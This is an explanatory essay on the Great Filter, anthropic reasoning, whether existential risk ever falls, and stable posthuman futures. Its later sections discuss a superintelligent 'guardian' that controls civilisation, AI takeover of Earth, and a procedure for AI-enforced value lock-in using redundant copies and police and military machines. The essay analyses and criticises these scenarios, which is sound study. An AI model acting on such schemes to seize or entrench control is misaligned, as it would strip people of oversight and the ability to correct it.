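Brewer and colleagues think that choosing a reference class is not a real problem. Someone born in Wales has evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the British population, and also that the British are a large share of humanity. These conclusions concern different questions, so they do not conflict. They require only that the class be large enough for the question, so a class used to assess whether humanity has a vast future must include future people. But someone must still decide whether machine descendants count as future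 people, and a doomsday argument about biological humans does not settle what happens to their successors.

### Simulated observers

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Xu interviewed, thinks SIA undermines Grace's conclusion. A civilisation that expanded could run computer simulations of people with experiences like ours. If it used even a small part of its resources for this, simulated people in our apparent situation could vastly outnumber the people on all the planets where civilisations fail. If there were a trillion times as many per galaxy, as Xu supposes, SIA would favour expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one.

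Even if there were only a one in a million chance that such simulations are possible and that simulated people would be conscious, SIA would still favour expansion by a million to one. Under SIA we should therefore conclude that we are probably simulated, and we learn little about how often unsimulated civilisations fail. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) suggests that SSA might also favour the view that we are simulated, if simulations of history are possible in the far future.

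A commenter on Cook's post replied that this is still bad news for us. If we are in a simulation, it will probably be short. If we assume that we are not in one, only unsimulated observers count, so SIA favours a late filter again. The reply is correct, but Grace's conclusion about our own future now also depends on assuming that we are not simulated, which SIA makes very improbable.

### Should anyone accept these rules?

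The main objection to SIA is that it settles scientific questions too easily. In another of Bostrom's examples, physicists have two equally good theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Grace's argument similarly reaches a conclusion about every civilisation in the Galaxy without evidence about any particular danger.

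The *Synthese* article finds this objection unconvincing and argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument. An older critique, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, finds the arguments for SIA either flawed or inconclusive. Brewer and colleagues reject using SIA alone. They combine the chance that a particular observer exists with the chance of drawing that observer from all those who exist. When they apply this method to how common life is, it does not favor universes with many observers, as SIA alone does.

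Other philosophers replace both rules with a rule for making decisions. Under Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, people take into account that all their copies will make the same choice, but they do not consider a hypothesis more probable because it implies that more copies of them exist. Xu and Shulman prefer an approach of this kind to SIA.

What this implies depends on a person's values. Suppose that the one civilisation in an early-filter world has a 50 per cent chance of expanding, and that each of the 1,000 in a late-filter world has a 0.05 per cent chance. A choice made on all 1,000 planets affects many more people today, but the expected number of expansions is 0.5 in both worlds. Someone who values the total amount of good in the far future therefore has about as much at stake in either world, and no reason to give the late filter extra weight. In Cook's model, such a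 person should act as if the chance that we are alone were 0.2 per cent, while someone who values average welfare should act as if it were between 70 and 94 per cent.

| Rule | Does our existence favour a late filter? | Does being early suggest a short future? |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, without simulations | Yes, strongly, but the filter need not be deadly | No, the effects cancel |
| SIA, with simulations | No, unless we assume we are not simulated | Not from our birth rank, but a simulation might be short |
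| SSA, people at our stage only | No | No |
| SSA, including later people | Yes, if expansion would create many more people in the class | Yes |
| Anthropic decision theory | No change in probability; its weight in decisions depends on values | No change in probability; its weight in decisions depends on values |

Grace thinks that anyone who finds one of her three rules probably correct should already expect larger filters ahead. How much larger depends on how much they trust the rule. Suppose someone gives SIA without simulations a 10 per cent chance of being right and would otherwise put the chance of a late filter at 20 per cent. A weighted average of the two results raises that chance to about 28 per cent, which includes cases where civilisations survive but never leave home.

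## Does the danger ever end?

Sagan and Amodei both compare the danger to adolescence, but a civilisation might never outgrow it. If dangerous inventions keep arriving, or old ones stay within the reach of many people, a species that has survived for a thousand years may be no safer than when it began. How quickly the risk falls, if it falls at all, affects how many civilisations last long enough to spread and whether the survivors are ever secure.

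### Four kinds of future

In "The Future of Humanity", Bostrom sorts humanity's possible long-term futures into four families:

- **Extinction:** humanity dies out and leaves no successor.
- **Recurrent collapse:** civilisation falls and recovers again and again, without end.
- **Plateau:** technology stops at or somewhat above its present level, and life stays recognisably human.
- **Posthumanity:** technology or economic growth radically changes the conditions of life, for example by making lives far longer or running human minds on computers.

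He doubts that the middle two would last. An endless cycle of collapse needs a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill the species. The cause must also be impossible to avoid through luck or better planning, because a civilisation that avoided it would break the pattern. Each cycle also gives the species another chance to die out or break through to something new, so even a small chance per cycle would probably end the pattern eventually.

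A plateau requires something to stop technology for good. Bostrom sees no physical law that rules out a posthuman condition. If people could solve the technical problems one at a time, difficulty alone would only delay it. To prevent it, the difficulty would have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. Humanity might instead decide to stop, but that decision would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it, perhaps through mind control or worldwide surveillance, might change life so much that the result would count as posthuman. Bostrom still thinks a plateau could outlast a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system might preserve the status quo.

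Over a long enough time, Bostrom expects either extinction or posthumanity. Extinction is permanent, but a posthuman civilisation could later fall back or die out, so reaching posthumanity does not by itself end the danger. He gives three reasons why the next few centuries might still be a critical phase. A superintelligence could plan for survival, colonies could spread the risk, and most revolutionary technologies might already exist by then, so any that were bound to destroy us would have done so.

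### How quickly the risk must fall

Bostrom mentions that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. That person would never age but would still die eventually, because any fixed risk is fatal if it continues for ever. A civilisation with a constant risk of ruin would also be ruined eventually. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it has an even chance of surviving for about 700 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

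Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general condition for survival. If X is the sum of the hazard rates in all the years up to a given date, the chance of surviving to that date is

e^(−X)

A civilisation has some chance of surviving for ever only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X, its total over all future years, finite. This calculation leaves out natural disasters, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner, citing earlier research, estimate cause less than one extinction per 870,000 years.

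If a civilisation's risk of ruin is 0.1 per cent a year in the first century and halves in each later century, the first century adds 0.1 to X, the sum of the yearly risks. The second adds 0.05 and the third 0.025, and the total never exceeds 0.2. The chance of surviving for ever is then e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. If the risk falls more slowly, to half its initial level after 100 years, a third after 200 and a quarter after 300, X grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain.

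| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 37% | 0.005% | almost zero | zero |
| falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% | zero |
| halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A danger that never ends is not necessarily a Great Filter, because a species does not have to survive for ever to spread through space. In the middle row, every civilisation eventually dies, but 40 per cent last a million years, which Hanson thought was ample time to begin expanding.

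### The time of perils

Sagan's phrase "the time of perils" is now the name for a view, shared by the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, that existential risk is high now because technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this view is poorly supported and that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on it.

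He starts with a model in which the chance of catastrophe is r in every century. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is four if r is 20 per cent. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise the expectation only to five, because a catastrophe would probably still follow soon.

The gain from reducing this century's risk can be much larger if the danger ends. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that cuts that risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. He measures the gain in centuries of human life at their present value.

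| Length of the time of perils | Chance of surviving it | Gain if later risk is 1% a century | Gain if it is 0.1% | Gain if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gain from reducing risk now is very large only if the time of perils is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

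A short time of perils would also leave too many civilisations alive to explain why we see none, since 64 per cent would survive two centuries of it. At the same level of risk, it would have to last about 5,700 years for only three in a million to survive.

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad's general objection is that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, since future technology will be more powerful. Anyone who expects risk to fall must explain what will bring it down.

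### Growing wiser

Sagan's answer was that humanity must become wiser, because he thought its wisdom had not kept up with its power. Ord develops the idea by comparing humanity to a young person who may yet acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why humanity would become so much wiser, or how wisdom would reduce risk by enough. Cutting the risk from 20 per cent a century to 0.1 per cent would be a 200-fold reduction. He accepts that people may become less prejudiced and think more about global risks, but considers these trends far too weak to reduce risk that much.

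Thorstad also examines particular virtues, such as patience and unity. A patient government would make sacrifices for people in the distant future, but voters might reject one that was much more patient than they were. A government of all humanity would have twenty times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and so, Thorstad argues, at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Compared with China or India, which each have more than 15 per cent, it would have less than seven times as much reason.

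That calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. Two rival powers may both dread extinction and still race to build a dangerous weapon, because each fears the other more. A united world would have no such race, so its risk could fall more than twentyfold even if nobody cared more about the future. But someone would still have to explain how humanity would unite within a few centuries and stay united.

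### Growing richer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a way for risk to fall without human character improving. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which damage rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to clean up.

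In their model, technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that it does consume and sacrifices the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk unless society becomes more cautious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society could reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from growth on safety. They also assume that β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

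At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the risk rises. Later, safety becomes worth some lost consumption, and the risk falls. Civilisation may survive for ever if the risk falls fast enough, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an additional unit by more than half, the risk eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough. If the value falls by exactly half, the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow. If the value falls by less than half, the risk settles at a constant level.

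Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example with economic assumptions they consider typical. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent. The risk rises for about another 25 years, then starts to fall, eventually halving about every 170 years. In this example, humanity's chance of avoiding a self-inflicted catastrophe for ever is about 65 per cent.

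Faster growth can raise the chance of survival, partly because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of ruin is 18 per cent if a stage lasts 200 years, but less than 10 per cent if it lasts 100. People also become rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stagnation is fatal because it leaves the hazard rate permanently above zero.

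This argument works best for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from living with a technology, rather than transition risk, which comes from developing it. If each new discovery carries a fixed chance of disaster, making discoveries faster does not change the total risk, and stopping would be safest. Faster progress can even increase the total risk if dangerous experiments are riskier together than one at a time. Having many people able to make a deadly pathogen is a state risk, while building the first superintelligence is largely a transition risk, so faster progress might help with the first but not the second. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

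The conclusion also applies to technology as a whole. Dangerous technology might advance faster while safeguards improve only at their old pace. In one example, this makes the sum of the risks infinite and ruin certain, where survival had been possible before.

Thorstad criticised an earlier draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which the risk came from consumption. He objected that AI and pathogens become more dangerous as knowledge advances, however little people consume. In the later model, technology can raise the risk directly, which addresses this objection. But the model still assumes that governments choose the best policy, which Thorstad also doubted. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse their result.

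Rivalry could cause such a failure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the earlier draft, argues that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for the model.

The model is also hard to extend to other species. Humans may value extra consumption less and less as they grow richer, but other intelligent species may do so more slowly. If the decline is too slow, a species could follow the best policy by its own standards and still be certain to destroy itself.

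### One attack after another

A society may be willing to spend money on safety and still be unable to achieve it. Thorstad gives the example of asteroids. Full protection would require a way to push them off course, but someone could use the same technology to steer one towards Earth. Ord therefore thinks research into deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea.

Sotos expects a similar problem with biotechnology. He argues that even if defences caught up with each weapon within a few years, attackers could keep finding new ones, much as hackers collect software flaws that nobody has yet repaired. If living things have a million weaknesses and each takes a year to counter, a civilisation could be exposed for a million years.

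The number of possible attacks is large. An influenza A virus has about 14,000 genetic letters, and Sotos cites a calculation that changing two of them gives some 880 million variants. Changing three gives about 12 trillion. Only a tiny fraction of these variants would be working viruses that the immune system treated as new, but that may still be a great many.

Some weaknesses might also be impossible to remove. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its surroundings, and Sotos imagines an attack that organisms could prevent only by losing this ability. Even a good defence is useless if the authorities fail to use it in time, so an attacker could target their decisions instead.

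Sotos shows that the danger could last for a very long time, but not that it must. His figure of a million attacks is only an illustration, and it assumes that each attack needs its own remedy. Clean air and physical separation would protect people against many airborne diseases, including some not yet identified. A civilisation could also survive without fixing every weakness. If the yearly risk from new attacks began at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the civilisation would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving such attacks indefinitely.

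### Spreading the risk

Sagan thought that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", because a species on one planet can die in one disaster. Sotos would treat a species on several planets as several civilisations, each with its own risk. If those risks are independent, settling more planets can make the species safe even though no planet becomes safer.

Suppose each settled planet has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying each year and founds a new colony every 500 years on average. If these deaths and foundings happen at random, the chance that a planet and all the colonies descended from it eventually die out is the death rate divided by the founding rate, which here is one half. With ten such planets, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

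Thorstad objects that the greatest risks would not be independent from one planet to another. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in 10,000 from natural causes and one in 1,000 from climate change. Both are small beside his total of one in six, much of which comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but people who release a pathogen on Earth might also send it to Mars. A few Martian colonists would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

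Colonies many light years apart would have years to prepare for a danger spreading from one to another. Thorstad accepts this, but he expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia, too long for it to end a short time of perils. Some authors think that expansion into space would increase the risk by causing wars.

His objection is a convincing reason not to rely on colonies to save humanity soon. It gives less support to the idea that the danger explains why we see no other civilisations. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, only about 5 per cent of civilisations would last 3,000 years, but out of a million, that would leave about 50,000 with time to settle other stars.

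### AI as a guardian

A superintelligence might end the danger much sooner than colonies could, by detecting attacks early, designing defences and stopping people from misusing technology. It might need to control the whole civilisation to do so. Thorstad does not try to answer this argument, because it depends on too many open questions about AI.

Building a guardian means taking one large risk to reduce the risk in later years. If the attempt carried a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the risk afterwards started at 0.01 per cent a year and halved every century, the civilisation would have about a 69 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it instead stayed at a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, its chance would be zero. A civilisation with other ways of reducing its risk might do better to wait.

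The guardian would also have to stay reliable. If it had a fixed one-in-100,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, half of the civilisations that depended on such a guardian would be gone within about 70,000 years. To provide lasting safety, the guardian would have to keep reducing its own chance of failure.

### An urn of inventions

Some inventions may be so dangerous that no civilisation organised like ours could survive them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. As Bostrom and van der Merwe explain in a shorter account, *How vulnerable is the world?*, most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial, and others have brought both benefit and harm. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

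In one example, which Hanson quotes in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might then try to ban nuclear physics, or even to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. Otherwise, civil wars might continue until nobody could assemble a bomb from the ruins.

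Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will reach a level that makes the ruin of civilisation almost certain, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". The present world is in this condition, which has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have many different motives.

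The ruin he means can fall far short of extinction. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his paper, gives the threshold as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in global output that lasts over a decade. Survivors might rebuild, so the hypothesis could be true of every species without explaining why we see no signs of other civilizations.

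Whether the danger ends depends partly on how many important inventions remain to be made. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball, a civilisation is more likely than not to draw one within about 700 inventions. If only 100 remain, the chance of never drawing one is about 90 per cent. At technological maturity few important inventions would remain, so most of the transition risk would be over. But the state risk would remain, because a civilisation cannot easily forget an invention. A recipe for a deadly pathogen might do no harm for a thousand years until someone used it and ruined the civilisation.

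Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive such inventions would require much stronger policing and global governance. If one malicious person could use biotechnology to kill billions, the police would have to detect and stop every attempt, which seems to require watching everyone in real time. Bostrom says only that such a black ball would make mass surveillance necessary. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often misread him as saying the world needs it now. He thinks the strength of the reason for creating it is roughly proportional to the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and he also discusses the drawbacks.

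*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technology need not keep developing. The rarity of such people lowers the risk but may not be enough, because if millions of people were able to cause a catastrophe, even a very small fraction who wanted to could be fatal. Halting development would prevent the invention of more technologies that could destroy civilisation. But a civilisation that stopped inventing would also stop improving its defences, and any risk from its existing technology would continue.

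Sotos doubts that anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce the chance of an attack to zero. To survive indefinitely, a civilisation would need that chance to keep shrinking, though it would not have to reach zero. A surveillance system that missed the same small share of attacks every century would only postpone the civilisation's end. The system could also cause an existential catastrophe without extinction, if its controllers became tyrants whom nobody could ever overthrow.

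## Would enhanced humans and artificial minds reach a stable state?

A civilisation could last a million years and still lose everything its founders cared about, because machines might replace its members or its members might come to want things their ancestors would have hated. A species that avoids ruin has therefore not necessarily reached a stable state, which is a condition that tends to last for a very long time once reached.

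### Four things that might last

Writers on stable futures often have different things in mind. At least four matter here, and each can last while another disappears.

| What lasts | Meaning | Example in which something else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | the species or its successors continue to exist | machine societies flourish, but none of their members is conscious |
| Values | the most powerful agents keep the same aims | a people keeps its ideals through many changes of government |
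| Political order | the same ruler or balance of power stays in place | a world government lasts while its aims drift |
| Consciousness | some minds continue to have experiences | conscious people live on under values their ancestors opposed |

All the destinations discussed below could count as posthumanity, one of Bostrom's four families of futures, so the label does little to distinguish them. A claim that intelligent species in general share one destination also requires evidence that most survivors reach it and that few leave, because even an extremely durable state could be rare.

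### Machine successors

One proposed outcome is a postbiological civilisation, whose dominant minds run on machines. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably of this kind. His main premise, the Intelligence Principle, is that the drive to maintain, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. Any society that can increase its intelligence will therefore do so, or risk losing to one that does. Dick thinks genetic engineering might help for a while, but that the structure of the brain limits it, so machines eventually become dominant.

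Dick expects the change to be quick. A civilisation less than a century into its computer age is still biological. Over the next several centuries it may mix machines with genetically engineered people, and after a thousand years it is almost certainly postbiological. Since intelligence could have evolved in the Galaxy four or five billion years ago, the machine stage might last a billion years. He therefore concludes that only about one civilisation in a million is biological. The astronomer Martin Rees has similarly suggested that organic intelligence is a brief phase before a much longer era of machines.

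The ratio of one in a million depends on how many civilisations survive. Suppose that every civilisation spends a thousand years in the biological stage, but only one in a million survives it and then lasts a billion years. At any time there would be about as many biological civilisations as postbiological ones. Dick thinks it is too pessimistic to believe that a man-made catastrophe could wipe out civilisation completely, but his argument is mainly about what long-lived survivors would be like, so it is weak evidence that many exist.

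The Intelligence Principle is also uncertain. Dick admits that he is extrapolating from trends on Earth and that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution. Competition favors intelligence only to the extent that it helps its possessors survive and spread. A simple machine that gathered energy and copied itself quickly might outgrow a more intelligent one.

The arrival of machines need not be the last change. Cirkovic (2018), in *Post-postbiological evolution?*, notes that writers in many fields assume technology will soon replace biology entirely, and his title raises the possibility of a further stage. Dick also allows for one, and mentions a novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which galactic civilisations build a mind without a body. Such a stage is hard to describe but worth taking seriously, because evolved creatures inherit most of their nature and can alter it only slowly, whereas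 a machine may be able to rewrite itself. Replacing biology could therefore remove one of the things that kept a species stable.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that these machines would be conscious. In humans, consciousness seems to accompany slow, deliberate work on unfamiliar problems, while practised skills run largely without it. A superintelligence might have mastered so much that almost nothing was unfamiliar. The argument is inconclusive, because a superintelligence might set itself harder problems, and the link between novelty and consciousness may be peculiar to brains like ours. But if Schneider is right, a civilisation could last for billions of years without any conscious members.

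### What genetic enhancement would change

A species might hope to avoid replacement by improving its own members. Genetic enhancement could make people healthier, cleverer and longer-lived. If it also made them less inclined to mass violence, it would reduce the yearly risk from engineered pathogens.

Human enhancement would struggle to keep pace with AI, mainly because each improvement to embryos takes a generation to show its full effect. If each 20-year generation were 10 per cent more able than the last, and AI improved by 10 per cent per year, then after a century people would be about 1.6 times as able and AI about 14,000 times. These figures are invented, and ability has no agreed scale, but people would need far larger gains per generation to make up for the slower pace. Treating adults would be faster, though it would have to work on brains that had already grown.

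The alternative is to hold AI back. Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued in a 1966 book, which Dick quotes, that a society could avoid domination by intelligent machines only by keeping them distinctly less intelligent than itself and regularly destroying them or clearing their memories. Every group able to build such machines would have to do the same, which is as hard as giving up any other useful technology.

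Enhancement might do more to change what people want. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that most people have far fewer children than they could. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. If technology stood still, evolution would probably favour a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. Parents choosing their children's genes could speed this up. If one couple in a thousand had four children and gave each of them the desire to do the same, while everyone else had two, the large families would make up just over half the population after ten generations.

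Hanson argues that control over genes speeds up variation but does not end selection. To escape selection, a species would need worldwide control over reproduction, and probably over local economic growth and the spread of ideas. Its politics would also have to be undemocratic enough to stop fast-growing groups from changing the rules. Without such control, enhanced people would keep evolving, perhaps faster than before.

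### Competition among copyable minds

Selection would work fastest on minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads, which are human minds running on computers, could double in days or less because a copy needs no childhood. At one doubling a day, a single mind would have about a billion copies after 30 days, if there were enough computers to run them. No economy could grow that fast, so income per mind would fall towards the minimum needed to keep a mind running. A welfare system that guaranteed every copy more than this would go bankrupt.

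Bostrom describes two ways in which such competition could remove what people value. In the first, uploads save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and finally their decisions about their own lives. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be only modules and combinations of modules, none of them conscious, forming what Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society", which is rich and technologically advanced but has nobody to benefit from it. In the second, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because minds that stop for music or friendship earn less.

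*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's later book, adds that employers might copy a mind for one task and then switch the copy off. It is unclear whether such workers would be happy. Selection might favour minds that enjoy work, but enjoyment would last only if it helped their work or at least did not hinder it.

Even a small advantage in growth rate would let one kind of mind overtake another. If one kind's growth rate is higher by g per year, the ratio of its numbers to the other's is multiplied by e^(gt) after t years. A kind that started with one-millionth of the other's numbers would catch up in about 1,400 years if its advantage was 1 per cent a year, and in about 14,000 years if it was 0.1 per cent. Both periods are very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

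Play and display might survive because they are useful. A peacock's tail is a burden, and peahens treat it as a sign of health because a sick bird could not sustain it. Uploads might likewise joke or write poetry to advertise their abilities. Bostrom doubts this, because uploads could copy themselves without a mate and an auditor could inspect their minds directly, much as a lender reads bank statements and ignores an expensive watch. Some burdensome displays also have little value in themselves.

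A stronger reply is that consciousness, or something close to a human mind, may be the most efficient way to do certain kinds of thinking. Modules might work well only if each fitted all the others, in which case whole minds would outperform minds assembled from modules. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether this is true. Bostrom argues against assuming that evolution will keep what we value simply because evolution produced it, but he does not predict either future.

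Minds that cared about more than growth might also survive on the property they already had, but they would become a shrinking minority as others took the unclaimed resources. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most of what the future could have contained would be lost.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could push people aside without uploads, a war or a plot by machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's labour and thought, so they cannot neglect human needs too badly for too long.

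AI could weaken both. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in such an economy with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI could do the same. If its police and soldiers were machines, it would also no longer have to worry that they might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

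Solving the problem in one place can make it worse in another. If the state ends poverty by sharing out the profits of AI, citizens will depend on it for their income when it no longer needs revenue from them.

The outcome could be mild or severe. People might be richer than ever but have almost no influence over what the economy is for. Or machines might bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe, even if no AI intended it.

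Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that declines without serious opposition, though conflict over new technology is common in history. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls this upheaval a social singularity and thinks it could redirect or reverse the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

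This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but a weaker reason to expect a happy ending, because opposition can fail or bring a worse government to power. Timing would matter a great deal, because workers can win concessions by striking while a country still needs them, but a strike has little force once machines can do the work. Countries that protected human jobs might also fall behind rivals that did not, the same difficulty that Bostrom's slower minds face.

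### One highest decision-maker

Bostrom considers two ways for a species to control its own evolution. The first is to stop ruthless competitors from arising. He expects this to fail because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Others might develop the same aims as they learned or enhanced themselves, and only a completely static society could prevent that.

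The other way is to change which kinds of mind prosper. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep a rich conscious life. But a single country that did so would grow more slowly than its rivals, so competition between countries would select against the policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could succeed, meaning a world order with one highest decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own rule. His examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligence, a lasting alliance, and a shared moral code that secured its own enforcement.

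He also describes a more violent route. If rival groups fought over resources, and advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the winning side might include some who valued things besides growth. They would be safe because their allies could never abandon them. The alliance would in effect be a singleton, but it would emerge from a destructive war that might instead have killed everyone.

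Space makes such control harder, because a government cannot quickly correct a colony many light years away. Bostrom suggests building into every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, stricter checks would make the chance of defection approach zero.

Each colony's chance of defecting would have to fall faster than the number of colonies grew. If the number of colonies doubles every thousand years while each one's yearly chance of defecting halves, the expected number of defections per year stays constant, and a defection is eventually certain. If the chance falls to a quarter each time the number of colonies doubles, the expected total over all future years is finite. A single defection need not be fatal, since loyal neighbours might contain it, but a singleton that expanded before it had good enough checks could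 create its own rivals. Bostrom notes that it could wait to expand until it had those checks.

### How AI could preserve values

Past rulers could not fix the future because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and their officials misread or ignored their instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, would remove these limits. They thought institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. When values or institutions are fixed firmly enough to last this long, it is called lock-in.

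Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how a dominant world power could enforce a constitution in this way:

1. Engineers train an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its aim.
2. The government gives this AI control over police and military machines, or builds machines that obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI.
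3. It stores exact copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same aims.

The fourth step has the least historical precedent. This government could consult a mind that had not changed since the founding, whereas a court can only guess what the framers of an old constitution would have thought about a new case.

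The third step also allows errors to be corrected. Suppose there are five copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of damage in a given year, and that every year the system replaces any copy that differs from the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance is about

10 × (1/1,000)³

or one in 100 million. With nine copies, it falls to about one in eight trillion. Copying by machine can therefore be far more faithful than teaching by parents or schools.

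Rulers might also live indefinitely, as uploads or with repaired bodies. In one scenario from Forethought's essay, Stalin fills the government, police and army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design citizens who sincerely approved of them, and would then hardly need to watch anyone. People might even make their own beliefs permanent, for example by making themselves unable to doubt their religion. Strong enough social pressure could bring this about without a tyrant.

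A lasting political order does not always require a singleton. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. A society that valued art and friendship would then be safe from more efficient neighbours, which partly answers Bostrom's worry about competition. Societies would still compete for unclaimed stars, and the distribution of power when settlement began might last forever.

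A ruler would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Thirty such stages would cover more than ten billion years. If each stage had a 99 per cent chance of success, the government would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long, but at 90 per cent per stage its chance would fall to 4 per cent. The argument therefore holds only if each stage is very reliable.

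### What could break a lock-in

If the engineers gave the first AI slightly wrong aims, every exact copy would have them too, and each would judge the others to be sound. The calculation about five copies also fails if one cause, such as an attack on a weakness in their common design, can damage them all. Like an AI guardian, the system would have to keep reducing that risk, however many copies it had.

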